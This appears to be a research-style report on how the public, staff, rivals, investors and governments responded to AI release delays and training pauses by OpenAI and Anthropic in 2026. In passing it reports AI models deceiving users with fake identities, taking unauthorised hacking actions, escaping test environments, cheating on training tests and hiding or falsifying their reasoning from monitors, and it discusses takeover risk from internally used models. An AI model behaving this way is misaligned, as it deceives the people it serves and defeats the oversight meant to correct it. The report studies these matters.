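Navigator's result is the only sign in these polls that opinion improved after a delay, and it is not a strong one. Net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, went from −9 to +1. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, that ten-point change would have a margin of error of at least eight points, and weighting would widen it. The improvement also doesn't fit well with other polls. Roser compared five surveys with randomly recruited samples and found more negative than positive views in all of them, including one Ipsos began four days after Navigator finished.

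Results from the groups that changed most are another reason for doubt. Net favourability rose in a month by 16 points among Republicans and by 22 among men aged 55 and over. In both groups, October's figure was within two points of December 2025's. The rise may therefore be a return to normal after an unusually bad September or an unusual September sample.

Republicans might also have reacted to President Trump rather than to OpenAI. The day after the company confirmed it was withholding GPT-6.1, Trump met AI executives at a summit and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. Still, 59% of Americans told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about the executive order he signed there, so the summit can't easily explain the whole change either.

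People kept using AI throughout. In October, 56% of Americans told Navigator that they used it at least weekly, seven points more than in December. This fits the prediction that a delay will reduce confidence in the delayed model more than it reduces AI use in general, but only the part about use can be tested, because no published poll seems to have asked how people felt about Astra itself. Navigator also found that 75% were concerned about criminals and other bad actors using AI for things like cyberattacks, so most people could recognise OpenAI's stated reason for the August delay as a danger. There is no earlier reading to show whether the delay increased that concern.

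### Trust in the companies and their leaders

Most Americans don't want AI companies to be in charge of AI. In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) likewise reported that most voters did not trust the companies' leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. A voluntary delay is one of those decisions. Someone could be glad that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 and still object that OpenAI alone got to choose. The delay could then raise their opinion of the company's care without making them more willing to leave it in control.

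In late August, after OpenAI had announced its wider pause and Anthropic had argued that it didn't need one, *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026) reported on a CNBC Generation Lab poll of Americans aged 18 to 34. More than three-quarters did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman. These figures alone don't show that the pause explains Altman's slightly better score.

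But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta scored about the same as Altman without any comparable pause. And few Americans know who Amodei is. In Navigator's October survey, 83% were unfamiliar with him and 65% with Altman, while 12% viewed Amodei unfavourably and 22% Altman. The CNBC poll covered only young adults, who may know more about both men, but a gap this large suggests that many respondents said they didn't trust Amodei because they had never heard of him, which has nothing to do with whether his company paused.

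YouGov asked Americans a later question, *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), on 13 November, four days before the release of GPT-6.2. It covered the leaders of major AI companies as a group, so even a clear change in the answers would not show whether people had begun to distinguish OpenAI from its rivals.

Better data may exist, since Morning Consult interviews people about brands every day and YouGov sells daily brand tracking on 16 measures. Neither seems to have published ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic from just before and just after any of the delays. Morning Consult collects between 700 and 5,000 interviews per brand per month in each country. A researcher who compared the week before an announcement with the week after could detect a change of about four points with 5,000 monthly interviews, but with 700 the change would have to be about 11 points, which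 is more than most single news stories are likely to cause.

Public reputation rankings are too infrequent to show how people responded to a delay. The Harris Poll surveyed 18,523 Americans between 13 February and 3 March for the 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a one-point gap in 2024, while Anthropic's gap was only one point. These scores are a useful baseline, especially because they show that a national average could hide opposite reactions in the two parties. But another survey in early 2027 would come months after the last delay, and its results would also reflect other events since then.

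The Annenberg Public Policy Center is better placed to measure changes in attitudes to AI, because 1,241 of the 1,320 adults it surveyed in June and July 2026 had also taken part in February and March. If it interviews the same people again, it can see who changed their mind instead of comparing two different samples. It could also check whether people who had trusted AI reacted differently from those who hadn't.

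Nearly all of this polling is American. In Britain, YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most people had a negative opinion of AI firms, although tobacco and gambling companies were far more unpopular. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that majorities in most countries thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and that people in Southeast Asia were consistently the most optimistic and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. A delay by an American company might reassure Southeast Asians less, because they were less worried to begin with, or it might surprise them more.

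### Why the effect of the delays is hard to isolate

A national poll can miss even a large reaction if few people have heard the news. If 30% of Americans heard about a delay and it raised their trust in OpenAI by ten points, the national figure would rise by only three points, which is within the margin of error of most polls. Nearly all Americans had heard of the Johnson & Johnson pause. No pollster seems to have asked how many had heard that OpenAI delayed Astra, but the share was probably much lower, since two-thirds of Americans were unfamiliar with Altman.

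The delays also came amid other alarming news about AI. In the weeks around the first delay, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had reported models getting out of their test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unauthorised actions by models during hacking tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left. In September a number of AI leaders called for slower development, and Trump's summit followed at the end of the month, a day after the news about GPT-6.1. Data centres and job losses were also becoming issues in the midterm elections.

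If trust in OpenAI fell between July and October, the hacking, the departures or the delays could have caused the drop. The delays could even have raised trust while the other events lowered it by more. A single before-and-after figure shows only the combined effect, and surveying more people would not separate the causes.

A difference-in-differences comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic would help with some of this. Imagine that the share of people who trust OpenAI dropped from 30% to 27% over August, and the share who trust Anthropic from 28% to 22%. The difference between the two changes,

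(27 − 30) − (22 − 28) = 3 points,

would suggest that OpenAI's pause had softened its loss. But each company also had its own bad news that month. People might also have thought less of Anthropic precisely because OpenAI had paused and it hadn't, and the calculation would then exaggerate what OpenAI gained. The comparison would be even harder to interpret if many respondents could not tell the companies apart.

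An experiment would avoid these problems, but nobody seems to have published one on release delays. Researchers could randomly divide people into three groups. The first would read that a developer had found dangerous hacking abilities in a new model and released it on schedule with extra safeguards. The second would read the same report, except that the developer had delayed the release to finish the safeguards. The third would read nothing about the model. Everyone would then rate their current trust in the developer, the model, other developers and AI in general, so nobody would have to judge how their own views had changed.

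Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the delay itself, while comparing the second and third would show the effect of the whole announcement, including the bad news. The second comparison is closer to what a developer faces when it reveals a hazard that nobody knew about. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in the share who trust the developer. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 5,119 American adults for its February survey on AI, which would have been enough for all three groups.

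## When do people believe that a delay is about safety?

A delay can earn a developer credit for caution only if people believe the developer's stated reason. No pollster seems to have asked whether people believe these reasons. The best evidence comes from public arguments over models that developers withheld, especially GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Researchers and officials took the stated danger more seriously when someone outside the company had checked it, although these checks didn't settle arguments about the company's motives.

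### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version 8% of the full size, but withheld the full model, training code and dataset. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that the decision might be wrong, and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model.

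In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time while outside partners studied the biggest ones. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the models' writing was.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
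| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which OpenAI gave as a reason for releasing the full model. It had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. In August OpenAI had said that a worrying finding from a partner or malicious use of the half-size version might change its plan.

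Many AI researchers made fun of OpenAI's original decision to withhold GPT-2. Sophos (2019) collected some of the jokes, including Mark Riedl's claim that he had had a perfect story generator since 2010 but hid it to protect writers' jobs. More seriously, Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, in a post copied by Zeus News, thought OpenAI's concern could well be sincere. But he saw GPT-2 as ordinary progress that dozens of other laboratories could match within a month or two, so he didn't see what withholding it would achieve.

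The digital rights group EFF objected mainly to how OpenAI withheld the model. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full version before other researchers could, and had published a list of risks instead of a proper assessment, so even readers who shared its fears could not test them. It had also set no date or plan for release.

Opinion was still divided in August, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, argued that withholding it did more to slow research on detecting fake text than to stop imitators. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had been of little use because the model was so easy to copy, but that it might set a useful precedent.

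Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, later called OpenAI's fear "a misplaced worry", but said it had led the company to iterative deployment, its practice of releasing models step by step and learning from how people use them. When OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, its former policy lead Miles Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release, objected that the company seemed to be setting a burden of proof under which nobody could act on a concern without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger (Fortune, 2025).

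Brundage has a point, because OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 that the model would do little harm. But GPT-2 shows that developers don't always get credit for responding to a false alarm. In Eiser and White's study of a nuclear plant, managers gained trust when they responded openly to a faulty alarm. Other researchers could see why those managers had acted, whereas many of OpenAI's peers saw nothing alarming in GPT-2. Those peers were specialists, though, in a field that valued open publication, and nobody measured what the wider public thought.

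### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at hacking. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos found critical faults in every widely used operating system and web browser, and 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a small group of organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

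The UK's AI Security Institute also had early access. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But the systems under attack had almost no defences. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the result to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper.

About two months later Anthropic put a related model on general sale with added safeguards.

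### The charge that it was marketing

Altman told the podcaster Ashlee Vance that restricting Mythos was "clearly incredible marketing". He compared it to telling people that you were about to drop a bomb on them and then selling them a shelter for $100 million (Shopifreaks, *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos*, 2026). As the head of a rival company, Altman stood to gain if people doubted Anthropic. His comparison also omitted that Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of Mythos use and donating another $4 million to open-source security groups (Ingram, *Anthropic's new Mythos model*). Free use can still be good marketing if it wins customers who later pay.

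David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" before Mythos existed. 404 Media pointed out that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with him that such warnings are self-serving because they make AI companies seem more powerful and valuable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company would keep being honest and straightforward.

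Quanta Magazine (2026) made a similar charge against system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and failures. Companies publish these voluntarily, and a frightening story in one can be free advertising. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, included such a story but left out how people had prompted the model and intervened.

In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus argued that the tests were too easy because sandboxing, which limits what a program can do to the rest of a computer, had been turned off. He added that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than other recent models. His claim about downloadable models relied on a test in which a security company had already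 picked out the faulty code for these smaller models, although finding that code is much of the work.

*What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus's first reaction to Mythos, drew on Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity. Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had not published false-positive rates, or how often Mythos reported a flaw that wasn't there. Suppose a model reports 1,000 flaws. If 800 are real, a security team can act on most of the reports. If only 50 are real, the team must check an average of 20 reports to find each real flaw, and so must an attacker. The number of reported flaws is therefore hard to interpret without this rate. The objection applies less to flaws that Mythos turned into working attacks, because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists.

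### The replies, and what happened later

Anthropic's defenders replied that the delay was too expensive to be a publicity stunt. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) put the lost revenue in the billions. The delay was a costly signal only if the publicity was worth less than the lost revenue, and nobody outside Anthropic can easily estimate the publicity's value. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone.

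Another reply was that officials took the findings seriously. The Bank of England said that AI risk testing had intensified after Mythos appeared, and German banks consulted the authorities about Mythos. The US government later used export controls to delay deployment of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable. But Martin told Scientific American that organisations rarely suffer commercially for predicting disaster. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, also thought that security chiefs and vendors had good reason to focus on the worst case. The AI Security Institute's result is better evidence than the banks' concern, because the institute tested the model.

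Later events supported Anthropic's claim that such models could be dangerously good at hacking. Altman delayed OpenAI's own Astra over much the same hazard that he had accused Anthropic of using as marketing, and in September OpenAI concluded that Astra had critical hacking abilities. This makes it hard to argue that the hazard was invented, though it doesn't reveal Anthropic's motives in April.

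The same events also supported doubts that Mythos was a great leap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in test scores, but Swire said many of his colleagues saw "pretty much more of the same". A rival had a model with similar abilities within five months, as one would expect if Mythos was one step in progress that other developers were also making.

Marcus was right that no disaster followed in the first two months. But the restrictions and patches were meant to prevent one, so its absence is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April.

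In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the general release as proof of a routine he called "scare, hype, release". He noted that Amodei and other founders of Anthropic had helped write the GPT-2 announcement in 2019, and that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement. The pattern is real, but a sincere delay would look similar, because a developer that fixes a problem should then release the product. It is more useful to ask what changed during the delay. With Mythos, Anthropic added safeguards and the Glasswing partners had two months to patch their systems.

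### Whether warnings use up credibility

Some people who believed Anthropic's warning still thought it had handled the announcement badly. In one online debate, a critic argued that companies use up the public's limited patience for warnings about AI when they make alarming claims that also serve their own interests, and that people may then ignore a more serious warning later. The critic complained that the cybersecurity tests filled only about six pages of a system card of more than 200, and compared Mythos only with Anthropic's other models. In the critic's view, Anthropic could have tested competitors' models too, admitted its conflict of interest, and let independent evaluators present the findings. Another participant thought the glossy Project Glasswing website looked like a product launch.

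Others replied that a quieter announcement would have changed few minds, because people believe what they want to believe, and that leaks might have caused wilder rumours. They also thought Anthropic's main audience was governments and security experts, not newspaper readers. They added that it would be strange to tell companies to wait for extraordinary proof before reporting a safety problem, since people don't want carmakers or drug companies to do that.

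These positions can be reconciled, because a company can report a hazard early and let outsiders judge how bad it is. Nobody measured Anthropic's credibility before and after the announcement, so we don't know whether it lost any. Amodei doubts that warnings are the main problem. In remarks quoted by Willison (2026), he blamed the public's negative view of AI on a decades-old distrust of companies and governments.

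### What makes a reason checkable

Four things help outsiders judge whether a delay is really about safety: independent tests, a threshold the developer published in advance, a visible sacrifice by the developer, and consistent behaviour over time. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra involved a clear sacrifice but did poorly on the other three criteria.

OpenAI did give specific reasons. Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor about deceiving users and overstepping their requests (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model also sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

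Scientists who commented for Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. None of the three quoted here suggested it was a stunt. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car with brakes that sometimes fail. But he added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

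Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that companies would stop a release, and asked for independent oversight so that such choices wouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying problem. An outside tester could look for the same behaviour in new situations. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see, and wanted governments to set enforceable rules.

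A threshold published in advance makes it harder for a developer to choose a reason for a delay after the fact. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, it could point to the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, and outsiders could read the definition. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar", which is much harder to check unless people know what the standard was.

Shelving GPT-6.1 had an obvious downside for OpenAI. CNA's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company confirmed the decision one day before its annual developer conference. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) expected some people to call the decision a way to excite investors, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. By contrast, OpenAI wasn't yet selling its models when it delayed GPT-2,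 so it gave up little income by waiting.

Consistency was the weakest part of OpenAI's case. On the day the news broke, the AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In simulations, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers and carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, so the results may not show how it would behave in real use. Still, people could fairly ask why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 for deception while it continued to sell a model with a similar problem. GPT-6.1 may have been worse, but outsiders would need comparable test results for both models to know.

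A developer can change its mind without being inconsistent if it explains what it has learned. In the essay where he called the fear of GPT-2 misplaced, Altman also promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles changed. His criticism of Mythos in April is consistent with his own delay in August if new test results persuaded him that the danger was real.

### What a release delay leaves running

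A developer that delays a release may still train the model, use it internally and build other models from it. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos internally on 24 February, six weeks before it told the public the model was too dangerous to release. It had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use. But the most worrying behaviour appeared only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Withholding Mythos from the public could not have protected anyone from those incidents. Similarly, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but said it would build future versions on the same base model.

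Halting development is a bigger step. On 25 September, three days before the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, the second such halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition is hard to check because it depends on the company's own confidence.

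The public could easily confuse the two decisions, which came within a few days of each other. The difference matters for trust because most of Just Capital's respondents supported a pause in AI development, and a developer that only postpones a release hasn't paused development.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Notes post from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that delaying only a model's public release can make things more dangerous. The company can still use the model internally to help build its successor. If the model has harmful goals, it may pass them on, and it may be too late to intervene by the time anyone considers releasing the successor. Meanwhile, people outside the company see only older models, so they are slower to notice the danger and have weaker tools for defending themselves. The post therefore recommends against delaying public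 release unless the developer also slows development and internal use. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

The post also gives arguments against its own view. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and it keeps a powerful research tool away from competitors, who could use it to speed up their own work. It might also be a first step towards slowing development. One reader replied that the argument was really a case for delaying development and internal use, since a model used inside a company was probably much more likely to take over than one released to the public.

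The short-term argument for delaying Mythos seems stronger than the post acknowledges. Because 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched, an immediate release would have given attackers the same tool as defenders before defenders had time to use it. The benefit of delay shrinks as people patch their systems, while the gap between what the company can use and what the public can see may keep growing. A delay of a few weeks to fix known flaws is therefore much easier to justify than an open-ended one during which the company keeps using the model to build its next one.

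## How do AI developers' staff, rivals, customers and investors respond?

Many employees of AI companies want more caution, while some investors have objected to talk of danger. Rival developers say they would slow down together, but none seems to have stopped because another did. There is almost no evidence about how customers respond. These reactions matter because a delay sets a developer back immediately, while its rivals may share any gain in public trust.

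### Staff

Unlike the public, employees who tested a model know about its hazards before the company announces a delay. For them, the delay is mainly evidence of whether their managers will give up money for safety.

OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety or ethics staff when it announced its wider pause on 18 August 2026. Axios named Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would leave without a pause.

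Freedman may be right, but nobody can observe what those researchers would otherwise have done. The four people had left before OpenAI announced the wider pause, so their departures are little evidence of how staff reacted to it. Anthropic, which had said it didn't need a pause, also lost people, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. A better test would compare resignations from safety teams before and after each delay, at companies that paused and companies that didn't.

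Later delays did not reassure everyone. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people described the debates inside the two companies and said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards in training. Some also hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, and others wanted to stop training new models.

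Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

Employees who talk to a journalist are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the article can't show how common these fears are. But it appeared in late November, after OpenAI had twice paused training and shelved GPT-6.1. Employees can compare a delay with what they know about the models still in development, and some evidently thought these delays were not enough.

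### The Pacing the Frontier letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to do AI research. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to Notebookcheck, two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies.

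The letter's signatories wanted the option of slowing down later, because each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone. They did not ask anyone to stop work at the time. Fortune (2026) explained that this option would require a way to verify that companies were slowing down and to hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

Some signatories had doubts about the idea. The Decoder reports that Achiam, then at OpenAI, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

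The letter is therefore good evidence that many employees wanted companies to be able to slow down together, but weaker evidence that they would support a particular delay by their own employer. Signing also probably carried little risk, since some of their bosses had signed and OpenAI had helped with the wording.

### Rivals

Anthropic's claim on 14 August that it didn't need to pause depended on it following the safeguards in a 186-page report. The company had promised to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened that promise in February, according to Axios. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, so both companies were changing the rules outsiders could have used to judge them.

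Anthropic's statement may have appealed to customers who wanted new models on time, but no rival seems to have openly used OpenAI's pause to sell its own products. The harshest public criticism had come from OpenAI, when Altman described Anthropic's restriction of Mythos as marketing.

A month later Anthropic's position had changed. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers had to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the agents that hacked Hugging Face had behaved in ways that could lead to catastrophe in a more capable group of agents. He feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

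Amodei did not propose halting training. He wanted developers to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan has three steps:

- Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
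- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, so supporting them cost Anthropic much less.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours. OpenAI also promised to admit embedded evaluators, according to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). OpenAI's promise is the clearest example of one developer matching another's safety commitment, but it concerned inspection rather than a delay.

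Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely at its own pace. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI models, said that market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing and embedded evaluators but did not want a handful of companies to control the process.

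David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning a bid for rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. Within about two weeks, OpenAI had halted training again and shelved GPT-6.1. These voluntary decisions partly answer Sacks. But OpenAI was reacting to problems with its own models, so neither decision shows that it would slow down when nothing had gone wrong.

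### Customers and software developers

In summer 2025 OpenAI twice postponed an open-weight model, which software developers would be able to download and run on their own computers. Altman attributed the June delay to an unexpected research result and the July delay to safety tests.

Most published reactions to the July delay are comments. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* supported the delay and pointed to xAI's chatbot Grok, which had just posted antisemitic messages after an update. In a poll of the site's readers, 75% said AI companies should delay launches to focus on safety, 10% said they should do so only if there was a real risk, and 10% said delays hurt progress. Anyone reading the article could vote, and few of them would have been waiting to build a product on the model.

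The OECD's automated monitor of AI incidents inadvertently illustrates how people can interpret a delay in opposite ways. It classed most news articles about OpenAI's postponement as reports of a hazard, on the grounds that the company's caution reflected credible risks. But it classed another article about the same decision as background information, and described further testing as a responsible safety practice.

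OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August 2025, less than four weeks after the July announcement. To measure how much the delay reduced adoption, researchers would need to know how many developers chose another company's open model in the meantime and stayed with it. Download figures aren't enough, because there were no downloads before the delay to compare them with.

The 2026 delays should be easier to study, because OpenAI already had paying customers who could switch. But nobody seems to have published figures on switching or cancelled contracts that isolate the effect of a delay. Navigator's polls showed that Americans' overall use of AI rose that year, but someone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would still count as a user.

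Model routers, which send each request to one of several developers' models, could provide better data because their records show when customers switch developers. Researchers could compare OpenAI's share of requests in the weeks before and after 7 August, when it first said it was slowing Astra. They would have to account for price changes and rivals' releases, which could also make customers switch.

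Customers probably want different things. A company that has planned a product around a new model loses money when the model is late, but one that lets AI agents handle its accounts may be glad that OpenAI withheld a model that deceived users. Customers would have more reason to object if developers stopped releasing their strongest models altogether and sold only products for particular uses, such as science or office work. Some of Mills's interviewees favoured that approach.

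### Investors

Investors have reacted more visibly to calls for an industry-wide slowdown than to any single release delay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded when OpenAI delayed Astra. About 40% of the value of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The best evidence comes from Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay. The table combines figures from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) and *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai).

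| Share or index | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|
| ASML, which makes chip-making machines | −7.25% |
| Nvidia | −3.36% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.67% |
| S&P 500 | −0.48% |
| Communication companies in the S&P 500 | +2.79% |

If Nvidia would otherwise have moved with the S&P 500, its abnormal return was −3.36 − (−0.48) = −2.88%. This is only a rough estimate of the essay's effect, because oil prices and bond yields were rising and traders expected an interest rate increase that week. Nvidia had also lost about 5% over the previous four trading days, although earlier warnings about AI may have contributed to that fall.

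Shares in three AI developers, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explained that investors were separating companies that need AI spending to keep growing from those that could profit by cutting it. When everyone slows down, chipmakers lose orders, but developers may save money. These gains are little evidence of how investors would respond to a developer that slowed down alone, because its rivals would keep spending.

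Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company with a large investment in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13% that day. But Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. In June, SoftBank's shares had fallen by the same amount after reports, unrelated to safety, that OpenAI might delay going public (IANS, *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay*, 2026). SoftBank's shareholders may have cared more about when they could profit from OpenAI than about how fast it trained models. Lenders were still willing to back the investment, and lent SoftBank $11.87 billion for OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought (Stanciuc, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI*, 2026).

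Altman said OpenAI postponed its share sale because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The June reports make that explanation less convincing, because OpenAI's advisers had already warned that unsettled markets might push the sale into 2027. Safety may also have been a real reason, but the postponement is weak evidence of OpenAI's commitment to safety if the company might have postponed the sale anyway.

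Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale in November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic's call for a slowdown two months earlier did not prevent it from raising money. The first-day rise does not show whether the call helped, hurt or made no difference to the price, since shares often rise on their first day because the company and its banks set the offer price low.

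Anthropic's investors also disagree with each other. Some wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, while another told Axios that the company's warnings were credible.

### Governments

The Trump administration preferred self-regulation to a general slowdown but was willing to stop particular models. In the two months before the Pacing the Frontier letter, it restricted some advanced models and allowed others, under few published rules. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. By August the government also had a voluntary review process for new models but had not published the details.

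Officials' main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. Amodei partly agrees, writing that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, because a longer delay would create a serious risk to national security.

Many politicians outside the administration wanted more restraint. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to set up a shared framework for pacing their work, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill to require federal testing of advanced models before release. As the midterm elections approached, members of Congress also urged Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to act on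 AI.

Developers may hope that voluntary restraint will head off stricter laws. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But a delay gives legislators a reason to act, because the developer has admitted its model might be dangerous. OpenAI was asking for mandatory national safety requirements in September, so its lobbying wasn't simply an attempt to avoid regulation.

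### Who pays for a delay and who benefits

Axios described the developers' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if no one does.

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that may be hazardous. A developer that delays its model loses 5 in business. The delay also raises trust in AI companies generally, which is worth 3 to each developer. The table shows A's result first and B's second.

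| | B releases on time | B delays |
|---|---|---|
| A releases on time | 0, 0 | 3, −2 |
| A delays | −2, 3 | 1, 1 |

If B releases on time, A gets 0 by releasing and −2 by delaying. If B delays, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by delaying. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had delayed.

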